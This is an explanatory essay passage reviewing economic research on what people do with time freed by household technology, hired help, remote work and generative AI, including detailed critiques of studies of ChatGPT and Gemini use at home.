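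Poorer women worked in shoe and clothing factories, which hired mostly young, single women. Oliver Winchester, who owned a shirt factory, reported in 1860 that 400 women with sewing machines did the work of 2,000 sewing by hand, and that they earned $4 a week instead of $3. Some hand sewers lost their work, and Ager and Coluccia found that employment in dressmaking shops fell in towns where factories adopted the machine. But women's total employment rose, because cheaper clothes and shoes sold in much larger numbers.

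Richer women rarely worked in factories. Many people looked down on women who worked outside the home, and apart from teaching, few white-collar jobs were open to them. A sewing machine at home left them with less sewing to do, and on average they married more often, had more children and did less paid work. Some of them may also have joined clubs. Ager and Coluccia found more women's clubs in towns with a sewing machine shop, but only in those with many wealthy women. They don't claim the machines caused this, since they could compare the clubs only between towns, not over time.

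Nobody recorded which families owned a sewing machine, so the findings for home use depend on where shops selling them opened. Shops tended to open in towns with growing populations. After one opened, women's employment grew mainly in industries that used sewing machines, such as footwear. If women had simply gained free time, they should have taken all kinds of jobs. Girls who learned to use a machine at home may have been more likely to get factory work, or dealers may have chosen towns where these industries were expanding. The result for richer women is more convincing, because they didn't respond to factory jobs at all.

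Some women earned money at home with a sewing machine. Arenas-Arroyo (2025), in *‘The Queen of Inventions’*, studied Singer, which sold machines for five dollars down and three to five dollars a month. The full price was about $125, a quarter of an average family's yearly income. Singer sent agents from town to town and advertised how much women could earn by sewing for others.

Esther Arenas-Arroyo searched digitized newspapers to find the year the first Singer sewing machine agent arrived in each county. Ten years after an agent arrived, women in that county were about 0.3 percentage points more likely to work as dressmakers or seamstresses, a 27 percent increase over the average of 1.1 percent. The increase was 36 percent among married women. Women who headed a household alone had the largest increase in percentage points, 0.6. There was no detectable increase among Black women.

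These numbers are small compared with the number of women in paid work, and they cover only two occupations, so some of the new dressmakers may have left other jobs. The census also missed much of the paid work that women did at home. Census takers often recorded a wife who sewed for customers as "keeping house." Arenas-Arroyo checked the census for Boston and New York against city directories, which listed residents' occupations. In the directories, women were 20 percent more likely to be dressmakers ten years after Singer's arrival, while the census shows a 19 percent decline. Two cities are too few to prove much, but small effects in the census are hard to trust when the two sources disagree on the direction of change.

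The money apparently helped children. Ten years after an agent arrived, the share of children attending school was 1.7 percentage points higher and the share working was almost one point lower, with the largest decline in work among children of single mothers. The machine may have increased mothers' paid work while reducing their children's. Its effect on the family's total labor supply would then be smaller than its effect on the mother's.

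### Time for children

Richer women in Massachusetts had more children after sewing machines arrived, and appliances may have had the same effect on a much larger scale a century later. Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke argued in *The Baby Boom and Baby Bust* (2005) that modern appliances reduced the time needed to raise children and so contributed to the jump in American births between 1940 and 1960. If they are right, families used some of the hours that appliances saved to raise more children, which would have kept many mothers out of paid work for years.

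In *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*, Bailey and Collins (2011) found little evidence that they did. Household technology had improved quickly for decades before 1940 while birth rates fell. Between 1940 and 1960, births rose less in counties where more homes gained electricity and appliances. Women who had electricity as young adults also had fewer children over their lifetimes, on average.

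Counties with many refrigerators may have differed in other ways that reduced births, such as more education or more jobs for women. The economists' comparison with the Amish avoids this problem. The Amish, a religious community that strictly limits modern household technology, also had a large baby boom. Modern appliances did not cause it, and the actual cause could also have affected everyone else.

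The two effects may also offset each other. A machine that saves time makes it easier to have another child, but if it helps a woman take a job, she gives up wages when she stays home with a baby. Ager and Coluccia cite research by Daniela Vidart that found the spread of electricity in the early twentieth century reduced American births only modestly for this reason.

### Wealth, jobs and norms

Families need enough money to buy the machine, which is why a grid connection changed so little in rural Kenya. Among families that have one, the poorer ones have more reason to use the time it saves for paid work. Ager and Coluccia give the best evidence for this, because they compared richer and poorer women in the same towns with access to the same shops. A technology that only wealthy households can buy will probably add less paid work than one that spreads to poorer families. The installment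 plan may have mattered almost as much for women's earnings as the machine itself, since it let women who needed the income buy one.

The evidence on jobs is weaker because it comes mostly from comparing different countries and periods. Women in Tangier gained hours and didn't take jobs, while American women took office jobs in the 1940s as bathrooms spread, but the two places differed in much more than their labor markets. In Massachusetts, factory owners wanted women who could sew, and women could also sell their sewing from home, so they could earn money even if they had too few free hours for a regular job.

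Norms are the hardest of the three to measure. Nobody in these studies recorded what neighbors thought of working wives, and researchers mostly infer the stigma from the behavior they want to explain. Employers' rules give more direct evidence. In a 1931 survey that Cardia cites, 77 percent of American cities said they didn't hire married women as teachers, and 63 percent dismissed women teachers when they married. Appliances couldn't help wives get such jobs until employers dropped these rules, which may explain why wives' employment grew so long after the first electric appliances appeared.

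## What people did with time freed by hired help, remote work and AI on the job

AI agents resemble hired help more than they resemble washing machines. Someone has to load a washing machine, start it and hang up the clothes. A cleaner or an accountant takes over a whole task, and the customer only has to explain what they want, check the result and pay. Someone who uses an agent to renew an insurance policy has much the same three jobs. Studies of what people did when help became cheaper are therefore a useful guide to what they might do with AI at home. So are studies of people who gained time by working from home or by using AI in their jobs.

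### Cheaper help for highly paid women

In many American cities, immigrants do much of the paid cleaning and childminding. When more of them arrive, help becomes cheaper and easier to find. In a 2011 paper, the economists Cortes and Tessada compared cities in 1980, 1990 and 2000 to see whether this changed how women with high wages used their time. Immigrants also choose cities with plenty of jobs, so they used the places where immigrants already lived in 1970 as an instrument, because newcomers tend to settle near people from their own country regardless of the local economy.

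The low-skilled immigration of the 1980s and 1990s made household help cheaper and led women in the top quarter of the wage distribution to work about 20 minutes more a week. They also did less housework and spent more on housekeeping services. The share of these women who had a job didn't change. Most of the extra time came from women who already worked long weeks and began working more than 50 or 60 hours.

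The 20 minutes is an average over all women in the top quarter, including those who hired nobody. If one in ten took on a cleaner because of the lower price, each of them would have worked more than three hours longer. The average therefore can't show how much of a freed hour went to paid work.

In the World Bank's *The impact of low-skilled migrants on high-skilled women's work*, an economist reviewing the paper doubted its instrument because nothing explains why immigrants had settled in some cities and not others by 1970. The same things that attracted immigrants may later have attracted ambitious women. The review also describes a similar study of Italy, where immigration rose by almost six percentage points in the 1990s and skilled women worked about three hours more a week. The effect was larger for mothers of children under three and in towns with less public support for families.

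The 1980 Mariel boatlift gives a cleaner test because it was sudden, bringing a large number of low-skilled Cubans to Miami within months. *The effect of low-skilled immigration on women's labor supply* compares Miami with other metropolitan areas and finds that highly skilled women in Miami worked longer hours afterward, while low-skilled women worked shorter hours. Miami is only one city, but the result supports the earlier finding for highly paid women. It also shows that cheaper help can reduce the paid work of women who compete with the new arrivals.

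### Vouchers in Belgium and tax deductions in Sweden

Since January 2004, the Belgian government has subsidized vouchers that households can use to pay for cleaning and similar services. According to *What does state-subsidized outsourcing of domestic work do for women's employment?* (Raz-Yurovich and Marx, 2018), no comparable scheme in Europe has a larger subsidy. *Outsourcing housework and highly skilled women's labour force participation* reports that the employment rate of highly skilled Belgian women rose after the scheme began, both immediately and in the longer run. It attributes most of the rise to their greater ability to hire help.

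This differs from the American result, in which cheap help changed hours but not participation. But the Belgian evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it consists of national employment rates, which many things could have affected after 2004. The Swedish agency Tillväxtanalys, in *Industry-specific tax relief*, concluded from evaluations of the voucher scheme that nobody can say with certainty whether buyers work more.

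The scheme's effect on the cleaners is clearer. It employed about 149,000 of them, almost all women, and about a third of those working for the service companies had been unemployed before. When a family hires a cleaner, the cleaner's hours count as market work even if the family spends the freed time on leisure. An AI agent adds no such hours, so any increase in labor supply has to come from the people it helps.

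Sweden has much better data. On July 1, 2007, it introduced a tax deduction that halved the price of household services. The number of people using it grew from 46,000 in 2007 to 325,000 in 2010, and cleaning made up 89 percent of purchases. Halldén and Stenberg (2014), in *The Relationship between Hours of Domestic Services and Female Earnings*, linked each household's deductions to its members' earnings. They followed married women aged 25 to 55 whose households first bought help in 2008, 2009 or 2010. They matched each with a woman whose household bought none but who had similar earnings, education, children and parental leave in earlier years.

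The buyers' earnings then grew faster. To turn this into hours, the economists treated a one percent rise in earnings as one percent more work. They also used a tax agency survey in which an hour of hired cleaning saved the buyers an average of about 1.8 hours of their own time. The table applies this reasoning to the economists' most cautious estimates, for a working year of 2,000 hours:

| Hours of help bought in a year | Own hours saved | Rise in earnings | Extra paid hours | Share of saved time |
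|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72 | 2.4% | 48 | 67% |
| 70 | 126 | 3.6% | 72 | 57% |
| 170 | 306 | 4.2% | 84 | 27% |

Halldén and Stenberg summarize the first two rows as 60 percent. They conclude that the effect levels off when families buy more than about 100 hours of help a year, and that more of the saved time then probably goes to leisure. That fits Gronau's model, in which people take part of any gain as leisure, but Halldén and Stenberg also suggest that Sweden's cheap public child care may have met the need that would otherwise have kept these women at home.

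The women in the first row saved less than an hour and a half a week, about as much as the average American would save with software that halved the time spent on paperwork and shopping. Small savings can evidently become paid work when the person already has a job and can add a few hours to it. The study provides no evidence about people without jobs, because it excluded women who had earned less than 100,000 kronor, about €11,000, in the year before they bought help. The buyers were also well off, with average household income around the 93rd percentile in the 2008 group.

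Sixty percent is probably too high. The survey asked buyers how long a household member would need to do the work to the same standard, not how long the household would otherwise have spent on it. A family that used to vacuum every other week and now has a spotless house has saved less than 1.8 hours for each hour it bought. But if each hour bought had saved only one hour, the women in the first row would have added more paid hours than they had saved, and something other than free time would have to explain part of their higher earnings.

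A promotion is one possible explanation, since a woman who starts earning more may hire a cleaner because of it. Halldén and Stenberg checked for this by looking at earnings in the year before the first purchase, when hired help couldn't have had an effect. In the 70-hour group, the buyers' earnings were already growing 1.8 to 2.6 percent faster than their matches' in two of the three years. The margins of error were wide, but the economists subtracted two points from that group's estimate as a precaution. Husbands' earnings also rose, though less and not in every group, which suggests that the wives had been doing most of the cleaning.

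New help frees little time when it replaces other help. Halldén and Stenberg cite research on Norway's expansion of public child care in the late 1970s, which had no effect on mothers' employment, apparently because many of the working couples had already found someone to look after their children. An AI agent would also free little time in a family that already pays an accountant or has a grandmother who does the school forms.

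### The commute that remote workers no longer make

People who work from home save a commute at each end of the working day, when it is easy to start early or finish late. For *Time Savings when Working from Home* (2023), Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues surveyed full-time workers aged 20 to 59 in 27 countries in mid-2021 and early 2022. They asked nearly 19,000 people who had worked mainly from home during the pandemic how long their commute was and what they did with the time they saved.

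Remote workers saved an average of 72 minutes for each day they worked at home. They said they spent 40 percent of that time on their main job or a second one, 34 percent on leisure, 11 percent on caring for children or relatives, and the remaining 15 percent on chores, shopping and home improvement. That is an average of about 29 more minutes of paid work per day at home.

| Country | Minutes saved a day | To jobs | To leisure | To care |
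|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 | 42% | 35% | 8% |
| Germany | 65 | 31% | 46% | 8% |
| Japan | 100 | 32% | 39% | 9% |
| Singapore | 94 | 53% | 27% | 6% |
| Poland | 54 | 34% | 36% | 16% |

Workers in Japan and Singapore saved nearly the same amount of commuting time but used it very differently, so the length of the commute doesn't explain the differences between countries. Within countries, women living with a child under 14 spent about 11 more minutes of the saved time on care than women without one, and fathers spent about nine more than men without one. Men and women otherwise divided the time in much the same way.

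These percentages are workers' own rough guesses. The survey gave them six categories that had to add up to 100 percent, and none was sleep, so anyone who slept longer had to count that time under another category. Many leisure venues were also closed or restricted in 2021. The samples lean toward educated people, especially in middle-income countries, and educated people are more likely to have work they can continue at home.

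The extra work also differs from the kind economists usually model. In Gronau's model, a woman works longer because she wants to buy more. A salaried employee who starts at 8:15 instead of 9:00 usually earns nothing extra that month, so the employer gets the time free. The extra time still counts as labor supply because the employee works more hours.

### When a husband works from home

The commuting survey covers only how workers use their own time, but in a couple, time that one partner gains can let the other do more paid work. In *Remote Work and Women's Labor Supply*, Di Filippo, Escobar and Facal (2026) studied married American couples with a child aged eight or younger. They separated husbands in occupations where the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose steeply after 2019, such as software engineering and law, from those in occupations where it barely changed, such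 as teaching and construction.

Husbands in the first group became about 12 percentage points more likely to work entirely from home than those in the second. The husbands' weekly hours and earnings didn't change, but their employed wives worked about half an hour more a week, earned about 5 percent more a year, and were less likely to work part-time. Wives were no more likely to have a job. The economists think the gain was too small to cover the fixed costs of starting work, another example of the threshold problem.

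Some of these wives may have worked more because their own jobs had gone remote. To rule this out, the economists looked separately at women who had no degree or whose college subject rarely leads to remote work. The effect on their hours was about the same.

Time diaries suggest that child care explains the change. Wives of exposed husbands spent about 35 fewer minutes a day on child care as their main activity. The husbands roughly doubled the time they spent watching children while working, from about 14 minutes a day. These couples were also less likely to use day care and paid about 20 percent less for child care.

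The diaries don't reliably show what share of the wives' freed time went to paid work. They put the wives' extra work at an implausible 85 minutes a day. The diary sample is small, and the much larger American Community Survey, which puts the increase at half an hour a week, is probably closer to the truth. The husbands' commuting time fell by only about five minutes a day on average, so their wives benefited mostly from having a second adult in the house, which software that fills in forms can't provide.

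Husbands' unchanged hours are compatible with the commuting survey. If American remote workers spend 42 percent of the 55 minutes they save each day on their jobs, and only 12 in 100 husbands went remote because of the change, the average husband's workweek would grow by about 14 minutes. That increase would probably be too small to show up in a survey of usual working hours.

### AI and the length of the working day

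AI already saves people time in their jobs, and two recent studies reach opposite conclusions about what happens to that time. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used American time diaries to compare 2022 with 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It ranked occupations by how much of the work ChatGPT could help with, and left out the technology industry to study people who use AI rather than build it.

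Working time grew by 3.75 hours a week more in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking than in one a quarter of the way up. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours. In a second test, the economists used diaries from 2004 to 2023 and had a language model rate how closely about 9,000 influential AI patents matched the tasks of each occupation. The same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work, or 1.15 when they compared each occupation only with itself over time. The lost leisure was mostly socializing, relaxing and other activities away from a screen. Housework and child care hardly changed.

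They offer three reasons for the longer hours. First, AI makes an hour of some people's work more valuable, and wages rose in occupations where AI complements the worker. Second, AI helps employers monitor staff. When offices closed in 2020, hours grew more in remote jobs exposed to monitoring software. Third, workers with few other employers to choose from have little power to turn the gain into time off, and their hours grew most.

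The figure of 3.75 hours is hard to believe as an effect of ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey in which a third of organizations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If a third of workers in the more exposed occupation used it and nobody in the other did, each user would have had to work about 11 hours longer a week. The diaries don't record who used AI, so the comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed for office workers that year. The estimate of 1.15 hours is more plausible, although it covers every kind of AI over two decades, and hours may have been rising anyway in the occupations that attracted AI patents.

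In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 employed people in South Korea in May and June 2025. Of these, 51.8 percent had used generative AI for work, and 37.4 percent had done so in the past week. Respondents estimated how AI had changed the time each of their main tasks took. They also rated their current output on a scale where 100 was their output before AI.

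Workers who had used AI in the past week worked 3.8 percent less, or about an hour and a half less in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a few reported savings above 20 percent. Data analysis and problem-solving took 11.8 percent less time, but handling customer complaints was one of the few tasks that took longer.

The time saved did not turn into more output, and the correlation between the two was near zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept the gain mainly as on-the-job leisure, or time at work spent not working, because employers often fix how much workers have to produce. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output stayed the same.

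The figures only partly support this conclusion. On-the-job leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points of time at work, but a 3.8 percent cut in active work should have raised it by more than three points if people had stayed at work as long as before. Some of the saved time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps into shorter workdays. The estimates also depend on how accurately people remember how long a task took before AI. More than a third of users said their output had fallen, which may mean that many found the question hard to answer.

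### Why the American and Korean results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as work. In their Korean survey, Suh and Oh asked for active working time, excluding breaks and idle time. In an American diary, someone who was at the office from nine to five with an hour for lunch will usually report seven hours of work, however busy she was. If AI lets her finish her work at four and she reads the news at the office until five, her working time falls by an hour in the Korean survey but stays the same in the diary. This explains why the diaries don't show a fall in working time, but not why they show a rise.

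The rise could come from managers giving extra work to faster employees. The American comparison includes that work, but the Korean one leaves out most of it because workers compared their own tasks before and after AI. A worker can keep the time she saves if her manager doesn't know she has become faster, but otherwise she will soon have more to do.

The dates fit this explanation badly. If it were right, workers should have kept the time at first and lost it as managers noticed, yet the largest American increase came in 2023 and the Korean workers still had their slack in 2025. More likely, AI had little effect on working hours in its first years, the large American figure reflects something else, and many users gained an hour or so of easier work each week. This remains uncertain because neither study followed workers' pay and hours before and after they began using AI.

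A family that finishes its paperwork sooner can spend the hour as it likes, because no manager can claim it. Moroccan women spent the time saved by a water tap on leisure and friends. American households browsed more leisure websites after taking up ChatGPT, and they may also have been using time they had saved. The 40 and 60 percent figures in the table below come from people who already had jobs that could absorb more hours, so they are poor guides to what retired people or full-time parents would do.

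| Where the time came from | Who gained it | Share that became paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidized cleaning in Sweden (Halldén and Stenberg) | Employed wives, mostly well off | About 60%, and about a quarter for the heaviest buyers |
| No commute, 27 countries (Aksoy and colleagues) | Full-time workers at home | 40% |
| AI on the job in South Korea (Suh and Oh) | Workers who used AI in the past week | Close to none, judged by output |
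| Cheaper help in US cities (Cortes and Tessada) | Women with high wages | Unknown; 20 more minutes of work a week |
| Husbands' remote work in the US (Di Filippo and colleagues) | Employed mothers of young children | Unknown; half an hour more work a week |
| AI on the job in the US (Jiang and colleagues) | Workers in exposed occupations | Unknown; 1.15 to 3.75 more hours of work a week |

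## Records of how people use AI at home

Software that recorded activity on home computers was used to find that American households visited more leisure websites after they took up ChatGPT. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have also published analyses of what people ask their chatbots. These records cover millions of requests and avoid the main weakness of the Korean survey, its reliance on people's memory. But they don't show how long a task would have taken without AI. Researchers have to estimate that, and their figures for the time saved range from about five minutes a week to more than half the time people spend on useful tasks online.

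### Tracking home computers

*The Household Impact of Generative AI*, by the economists Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, uses data from Comscore, a company that measures website audiences. Comscore recruits households with rewards such as free software and installs a program that records every site they visit and how many seconds they spend there. The economists had data on more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024 and left out employer-owned computers. Their main results compare the browsing of about 43,000 households in 2022, before ChatGPT came out on November 30, with the same households' browsing in 2024.

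The economists used a language model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. The model listed the five main things people do on each site and labeled the site as productive, leisure or mixed. Two of the economists labeled the 70 largest sites themselves and rewrote the model's instructions until its labels mostly matched theirs. Google's search page and Amazon count as productive, Facebook and Instagram as leisure, and YouTube and Yahoo as mixed. In 2021, productive sites took up about 55 percent of browsing time and mixed sites about 27 percent, which leaves less than a fifth for leisure sites and advertising.

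"Productive" is a much broader category than home production. It includes schoolwork, which isn't home production because nobody else can do it for you, and any paid work that people do on their own computers. The labels also apply to whole sites, so searching Google for film stars counts as productive.

People often start using ChatGPT because something in their lives has changed. Someone who loses a job, for example, may use it to write cover letters and also spend more time at home and on job sites. If the economists had compared users with non-users, they would have mistaken the effects of unemployment for effects of ChatGPT. They therefore built an instrumental variable from each household's online activity in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

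The language model judged how many of a site's five main activities ChatGPT could do or help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five, Google three and Facebook zero. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing that went to sites with high scores:

**exposure = time on sites scoring 4 or 5 ÷ all browsing time in 2021**

The average was 10.7 percent. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT on their home computer, compared with 12 percent of the least exposed third. The economists compared households in the same metropolitan area, income bracket and age bracket, and controlled for the broad types of site each household used. They assumed that among similar households, exposure in 2021 affected later changes in browsing only by making people more likely to use ChatGPT.

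### How a 3 percent difference became a 350 percent increase

The economists estimate that adopting ChatGPT raised a household's leisure browsing by about 150 log points. A log point is one hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale, so browsing was multiplied by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is an increase of about 350 percent. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, rose by one log point, or about 1 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

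This large number is one small number divided by another. The table compares two otherwise similar households, one with 2.7 times the other's exposure (one unit on the log scale).

| Difference between the two households | Size |
|---|---|
| Chance of having used ChatGPT by the end of 2024 | 0.019 (1.9 percentage points) |
| Extra growth in leisure browsing, 2022 to 2024 | 0.029 (2.9 log points) |
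| Extra growth in productive browsing, 2022 to 2024 | 0.000 |
| Implied effect of ChatGPT on leisure browsing: 0.029 ÷ 0.019 | 1.53 (153 log points) |

The published figure of 151 comes from dividing the unrounded numbers. Among every 1,000 of the more exposed households, about 19 used ChatGPT that otherwise wouldn't have. The method attributes all of the group's extra leisure browsing to those 19, so the implied increase for each is very large.

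Dividing by 0.019 also multiplies any error by more than fifty, compared with about twelve for the same step in the South African study of power lines. Suppose exposure raised leisure browsing by 1 percent for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Correcting for this would lower the estimate from about 150 log points to about 100, which would mean adopters increased their leisure browsing by a factor of 2.7 instead of 4.5.

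School is one possible reason. Many of the sites with the highest scores are for pupils and students, and much American schooling still took place online in 2021. A teenager who did his coursework on the family computer that year may have graduated by 2024 and left it to a brother who plays games. The controls for broad types of site should remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it. However, the browsing of more and less exposed households followed similar trends in the year before ChatGPT's release, and their leisure browsing diverged only in 2024, when many more people were using ChatGPT. A change caused by school would probably have begun earlier. ChatGPT therefore probably did increase leisure browsing, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

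Random error alone makes the range very wide. The 95 percent confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from an increase of about 11 percent to 18 times the earlier amount. For productive browsing, it runs from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a tripling. The economists state that productive time didn't change. They found no sign of a change, but a large one in either direction would have been hard to detect.

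The main estimates also fit together poorly. Total browsing time rose by 124 log points, to about 3.5 times its earlier level. If productive browsing stayed the same and leisure browsing rose by 350 percent, leisure sites would have had to make up about 70 percent of browsing time at the start, but they made up less than a fifth. Smaller effects within the margins of error would fit together, which is another reason to think the true increase in leisure browsing was much smaller than 350 percent.

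In the last quarter of 2024, ChatGPT accounted for 0.4 percent of all browsing time in the panel. Only 16.3 percent of households had ever used it, so it took up roughly 2.5 percent of those households' browsing time. A site with so small a share is unlikely to have more than quadrupled their leisure browsing, even though one answer may replace half an hour of searching and so save more time than people spend on the tool.

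The panel doesn't cover phones, so it misses everyone who uses ChatGPT only as an app. It also can't distinguish new leisure from leisure that moved between devices. If a couple started watching films on a laptop instead of a phone or television, the data would show more leisure even though they rested no more than before. Time on productive sites didn't fall, so the extra leisure must have come from outside the recorded browsing.

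### Estimating how much faster people became

Blank and his co-authors also estimated how much more efficient ChatGPT had made people at productive tasks. They couldn't see whether anyone found a better job or a cheaper flight, so they inferred efficiency from how people divided their time, using a model they adapted from the video game study by Aguiar and colleagues.

They first measured how people normally divide extra time online. Rain keeps people indoors, so the economists used local rainfall as an instrument for total browsing. When total browsing rose by one percent, leisure browsing rose by 1.37 percent and productive browsing by 0.93 percent. Productive browsing thus normally grows 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing. Since leisure browsing had risen by 151 log points, they expected productive browsing to rise by 102, but it rose by one. They attributed the gap of 101 log points,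 equivalent to a gain of about 176 percent, to ChatGPT. They got their lower figure of 76 percent by assuming that ChatGPT also improved leisure browsing, but half as much.

These percentages don't measure how much faster people became. In the formula for chores, the hours people spend on a task change by the factor A^(e−1), where A is the gain in productivity and e is the elasticity. The economists' factor of 2.75 is the time the model predicted people would spend on productive sites divided by the time they actually spent, and it corresponds to A^(1−e). A is therefore 2.75^(1/(1−e)). Under the economists' preferred assumptions, e is about 0.84, which implies that ChatGPT made people somewhere between 30 and 500 times as productive at everything useful they do online. A gain that large is impossible from a tool that many adopters rarely opened.

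The economists compare their estimated gain of 76 to 176 percent at home with gains of about 25 to 56 percent for writers, consultants and programmers in workplace experiments. They suggest that people gain more at home because they are novices at most household tasks. This may be true, but the comparison is misleading because the experiments timed people doing a specific job, while the household figure comes from the gap between predicted and actual browsing. The household figure also depends on a shaky estimate of the rise in leisure browsing. If leisure browsing had risen by only 11 percent, the low end of the margin of error, the same calculation would give a gain of about 6 percent.

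People who spend less time than expected on productive sites may have finished the same tasks sooner, but they may also have moved some tasks to a phone or accepted a worse result. For example, someone shopping for a washing machine who reads one chatbot answer instead of six reviews saves twenty minutes but may buy a worse machine.

The economists' data on when people opened ChatGPT are easier to interpret. They divided browsing into 3.6 million half-hour intervals and looked at which other sites people visited around the time they used ChatGPT. In intervals with a ChatGPT visit, people spent 80 percent of their time on productive sites and 8 percent on leisure sites. The productive share was 25 percentage points higher than for similar households that never used ChatGPT, at the same time of day and day of the week. This is good evidence that people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done.

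Most of those things were not housework. Of the 30 sites most overrepresented around ChatGPT visits, about half are for schools, colleges or courses, and several others are for job hunting or writing. Amazon and eBay were unusually rare. Up to the end of 2024, any time people saved on their home computers probably came mostly from homework and job applications. Writing an essay faster gives a student more free time, but it doesn't reduce the family's unpaid work.

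A November 2025 draft of *The Household Impact of Generative AI* reported that adopting ChatGPT "reduces households' overall productive activities." By March 2026, the paper reported that time on these activities stayed the same. The later version also measured exposure in the calendar year 2021 instead of the twelve months to June 2022. In that version, the productive share of browsing falls by more than 21 percentage points, but only because leisure browsing grew. A fall in productive time would have been direct evidence that leisure had replaced chores, but if productive time stayed the same, that conclusion depends on the model's prediction that it would otherwise have grown.

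In *AI's big productivity boost?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Blank says that AI helps people with tedious tasks at home, but that they don't seem to use the free time to learn new skills. The panel doesn't record whether anyone took a job or worked longer hours, so it can't show whether some of the saved time became paid work. If someone watched an extra film and worked an extra hour, only the film would appear in the data.

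### Who started using ChatGPT first

The panel gives better evidence on who adopted ChatGPT than on what it did for them, because a visit to the site leaves a clear record. The table shows the share of households that had ever used ChatGPT on their home computer.

| Households | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| **Income gap, in percentage points** | **4.9** | **7.0** |
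| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| **Age gap, in percentage points** | **7.8** | **13.5** |

Measured as a ratio, the income gap narrowed, although the economists describe a widening divide. Low-income households were 59 percent as likely as high-income ones to have used ChatGPT at the end of 2023 and 66 percent as likely a year later. The age gap didn't narrow by either measure, and older households remained about 44 percent as likely as young ones to have used it.

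How useful a chatbot would be to older and poorer households explains little of the difference. In the 2025 draft, the economists calculated that exposure, their measure of this usefulness, accounted for 2 to 8 percent of the income gap and 3 to 13 percent of the age gap. Most of the difference comes from something their measure doesn't capture, perhaps confidence with computers or learning about ChatGPT at work.

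More recent data suggest that older people have begun to catch up. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT messages sent by people over 35 was 5 percent higher than a year earlier and had grown in nearly every country. The figures include only users who told the company their age. OpenAI publishes no comparable data on income, so it is unclear whether poorer households have caught up since 2024.

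The income gap matters more than the age gap for labor supply, because few people over 65 would spend saved time on a job. If poorer households are more likely to turn saved time into paid work, as they were with the sewing machine, AI's effect on paid work could be smaller at first than later.

### What people ask Google's AI

Google has published a much larger and more recent set of data. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. The interactions came from the Gemini app, AI Mode (the chatbot version of Google Search) and the service that lets developers build Gemini into their own software. The analysis of home life uses only the app and AI Mode, which supplied about 10 million interactions.

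Software first removed names and other personal details and classified each conversation as work or non-work. Gemini models then summarized the conversations and grouped similar ones together. The researchers discarded any group with fewer than ten users. The models matched each remaining non-work group to an activity code from the American Time Use Survey. The survey uses the same codes for the diaries its interviewers collect, so researchers can compare what people ask about with how they spend their days.

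Over 86 percent of the conversations worldwide were unrelated to paid work. Leisure accounted for 26.4 percent and education for 20.7 percent. Household activities, such as cooking, repairs and paperwork, made up 11 percent, shopping 5.2 percent, and professional and personal care services 4.8 percent. These last three categories, which contain most of the home production, add up to 21 percent. The 86 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps with housework, since people ask more questions about films, games and homework than about running a home.

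For the United States, the researchers divided each activity's share of non-work conversations by its share of the time people spend awake and not working:

| Activity | Share of AI conversations compared with share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic duties | Almost 20 times as large |
| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 times as large |
| Education | 5.8 times as large |
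| Shopping | Nearly 3 times as large |
| Household activities | About the same |
| Eating and drinking | About 18 times smaller |

Caring for household members also makes up a smaller share of Gemini conversations than of people's time, as do cleaning, cooking and laundry, which take up most of the hours of housework. Even within household activities, people ask mostly about planning and organizing. Among tasks that someone else could be paid to do, the most common topics are researching purchases and managing the household.

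Even with a ratio of twenty, AI can save the average person only a little time on government paperwork, because people spend so little time on it. If an activity takes up 0.1 percent of people's time and 2 percent of their conversations, the ratio is twenty, but a tool that did all of it would free less than a minute a day. The ratio is a better sign of where people find information hardest to get. The largest group of the conversations about government paperwork concerned licenses and the payment of taxes, fines and fees. Most people do such tasks rarely, so they have to work out the rules again each time.

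The report's claim that AI use covers activities that fill 98 percent of Americans' non-sleeping time means only that some people have asked Gemini about almost everything people do. If someone asks what to watch tonight, for example, the total includes all the time Americans spend watching television. The researchers' classifier labeled about 82 percent of the detailed activities in the time use survey as ones AI couldn't currently automate.

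Iscenko and colleagues also found that around half of the conversations about medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside nine-to-five office hours. They suggest that because AI is always available, people don't have to take time off work to get advice. This would help people with jobs even if the task took just as long. But weekday office hours account for only about 40 of the 112 waking hours in a week. If half of the conversations take place in those 40 hours, people are more likely to ask in an office hour than in an evening or weekend hour. The timing therefore shows that people can use AI after offices close, but not that they have moved many errands out of the working day.

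### The $100 billion estimate

Iscenko and colleagues estimate that AI could be worth about $100 billion a year to American households in unpaid work alone, assuming it saves the average adult 30 minutes a week. They didn't measure the time saved, and they note that nobody has definitive data on how much time AI saves at home.

The calculation starts from the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on tasks such as cooking, shopping, cleaning, child care and repairs. Each hour saved counts as $12.02, a Bureau of Economic Analysis rate for hiring someone to do the work. The table applies this method to several assumed time savings.

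| Assumed time saved | Minutes a week | Value per adult a year | Value for the country a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $56 | $15 billion |
| 2% | 21 | $223 | $60 billion |
| 2.8% | 30 | $313 | $84 billion |
| 5% | 53 | $556 | $149 billion |

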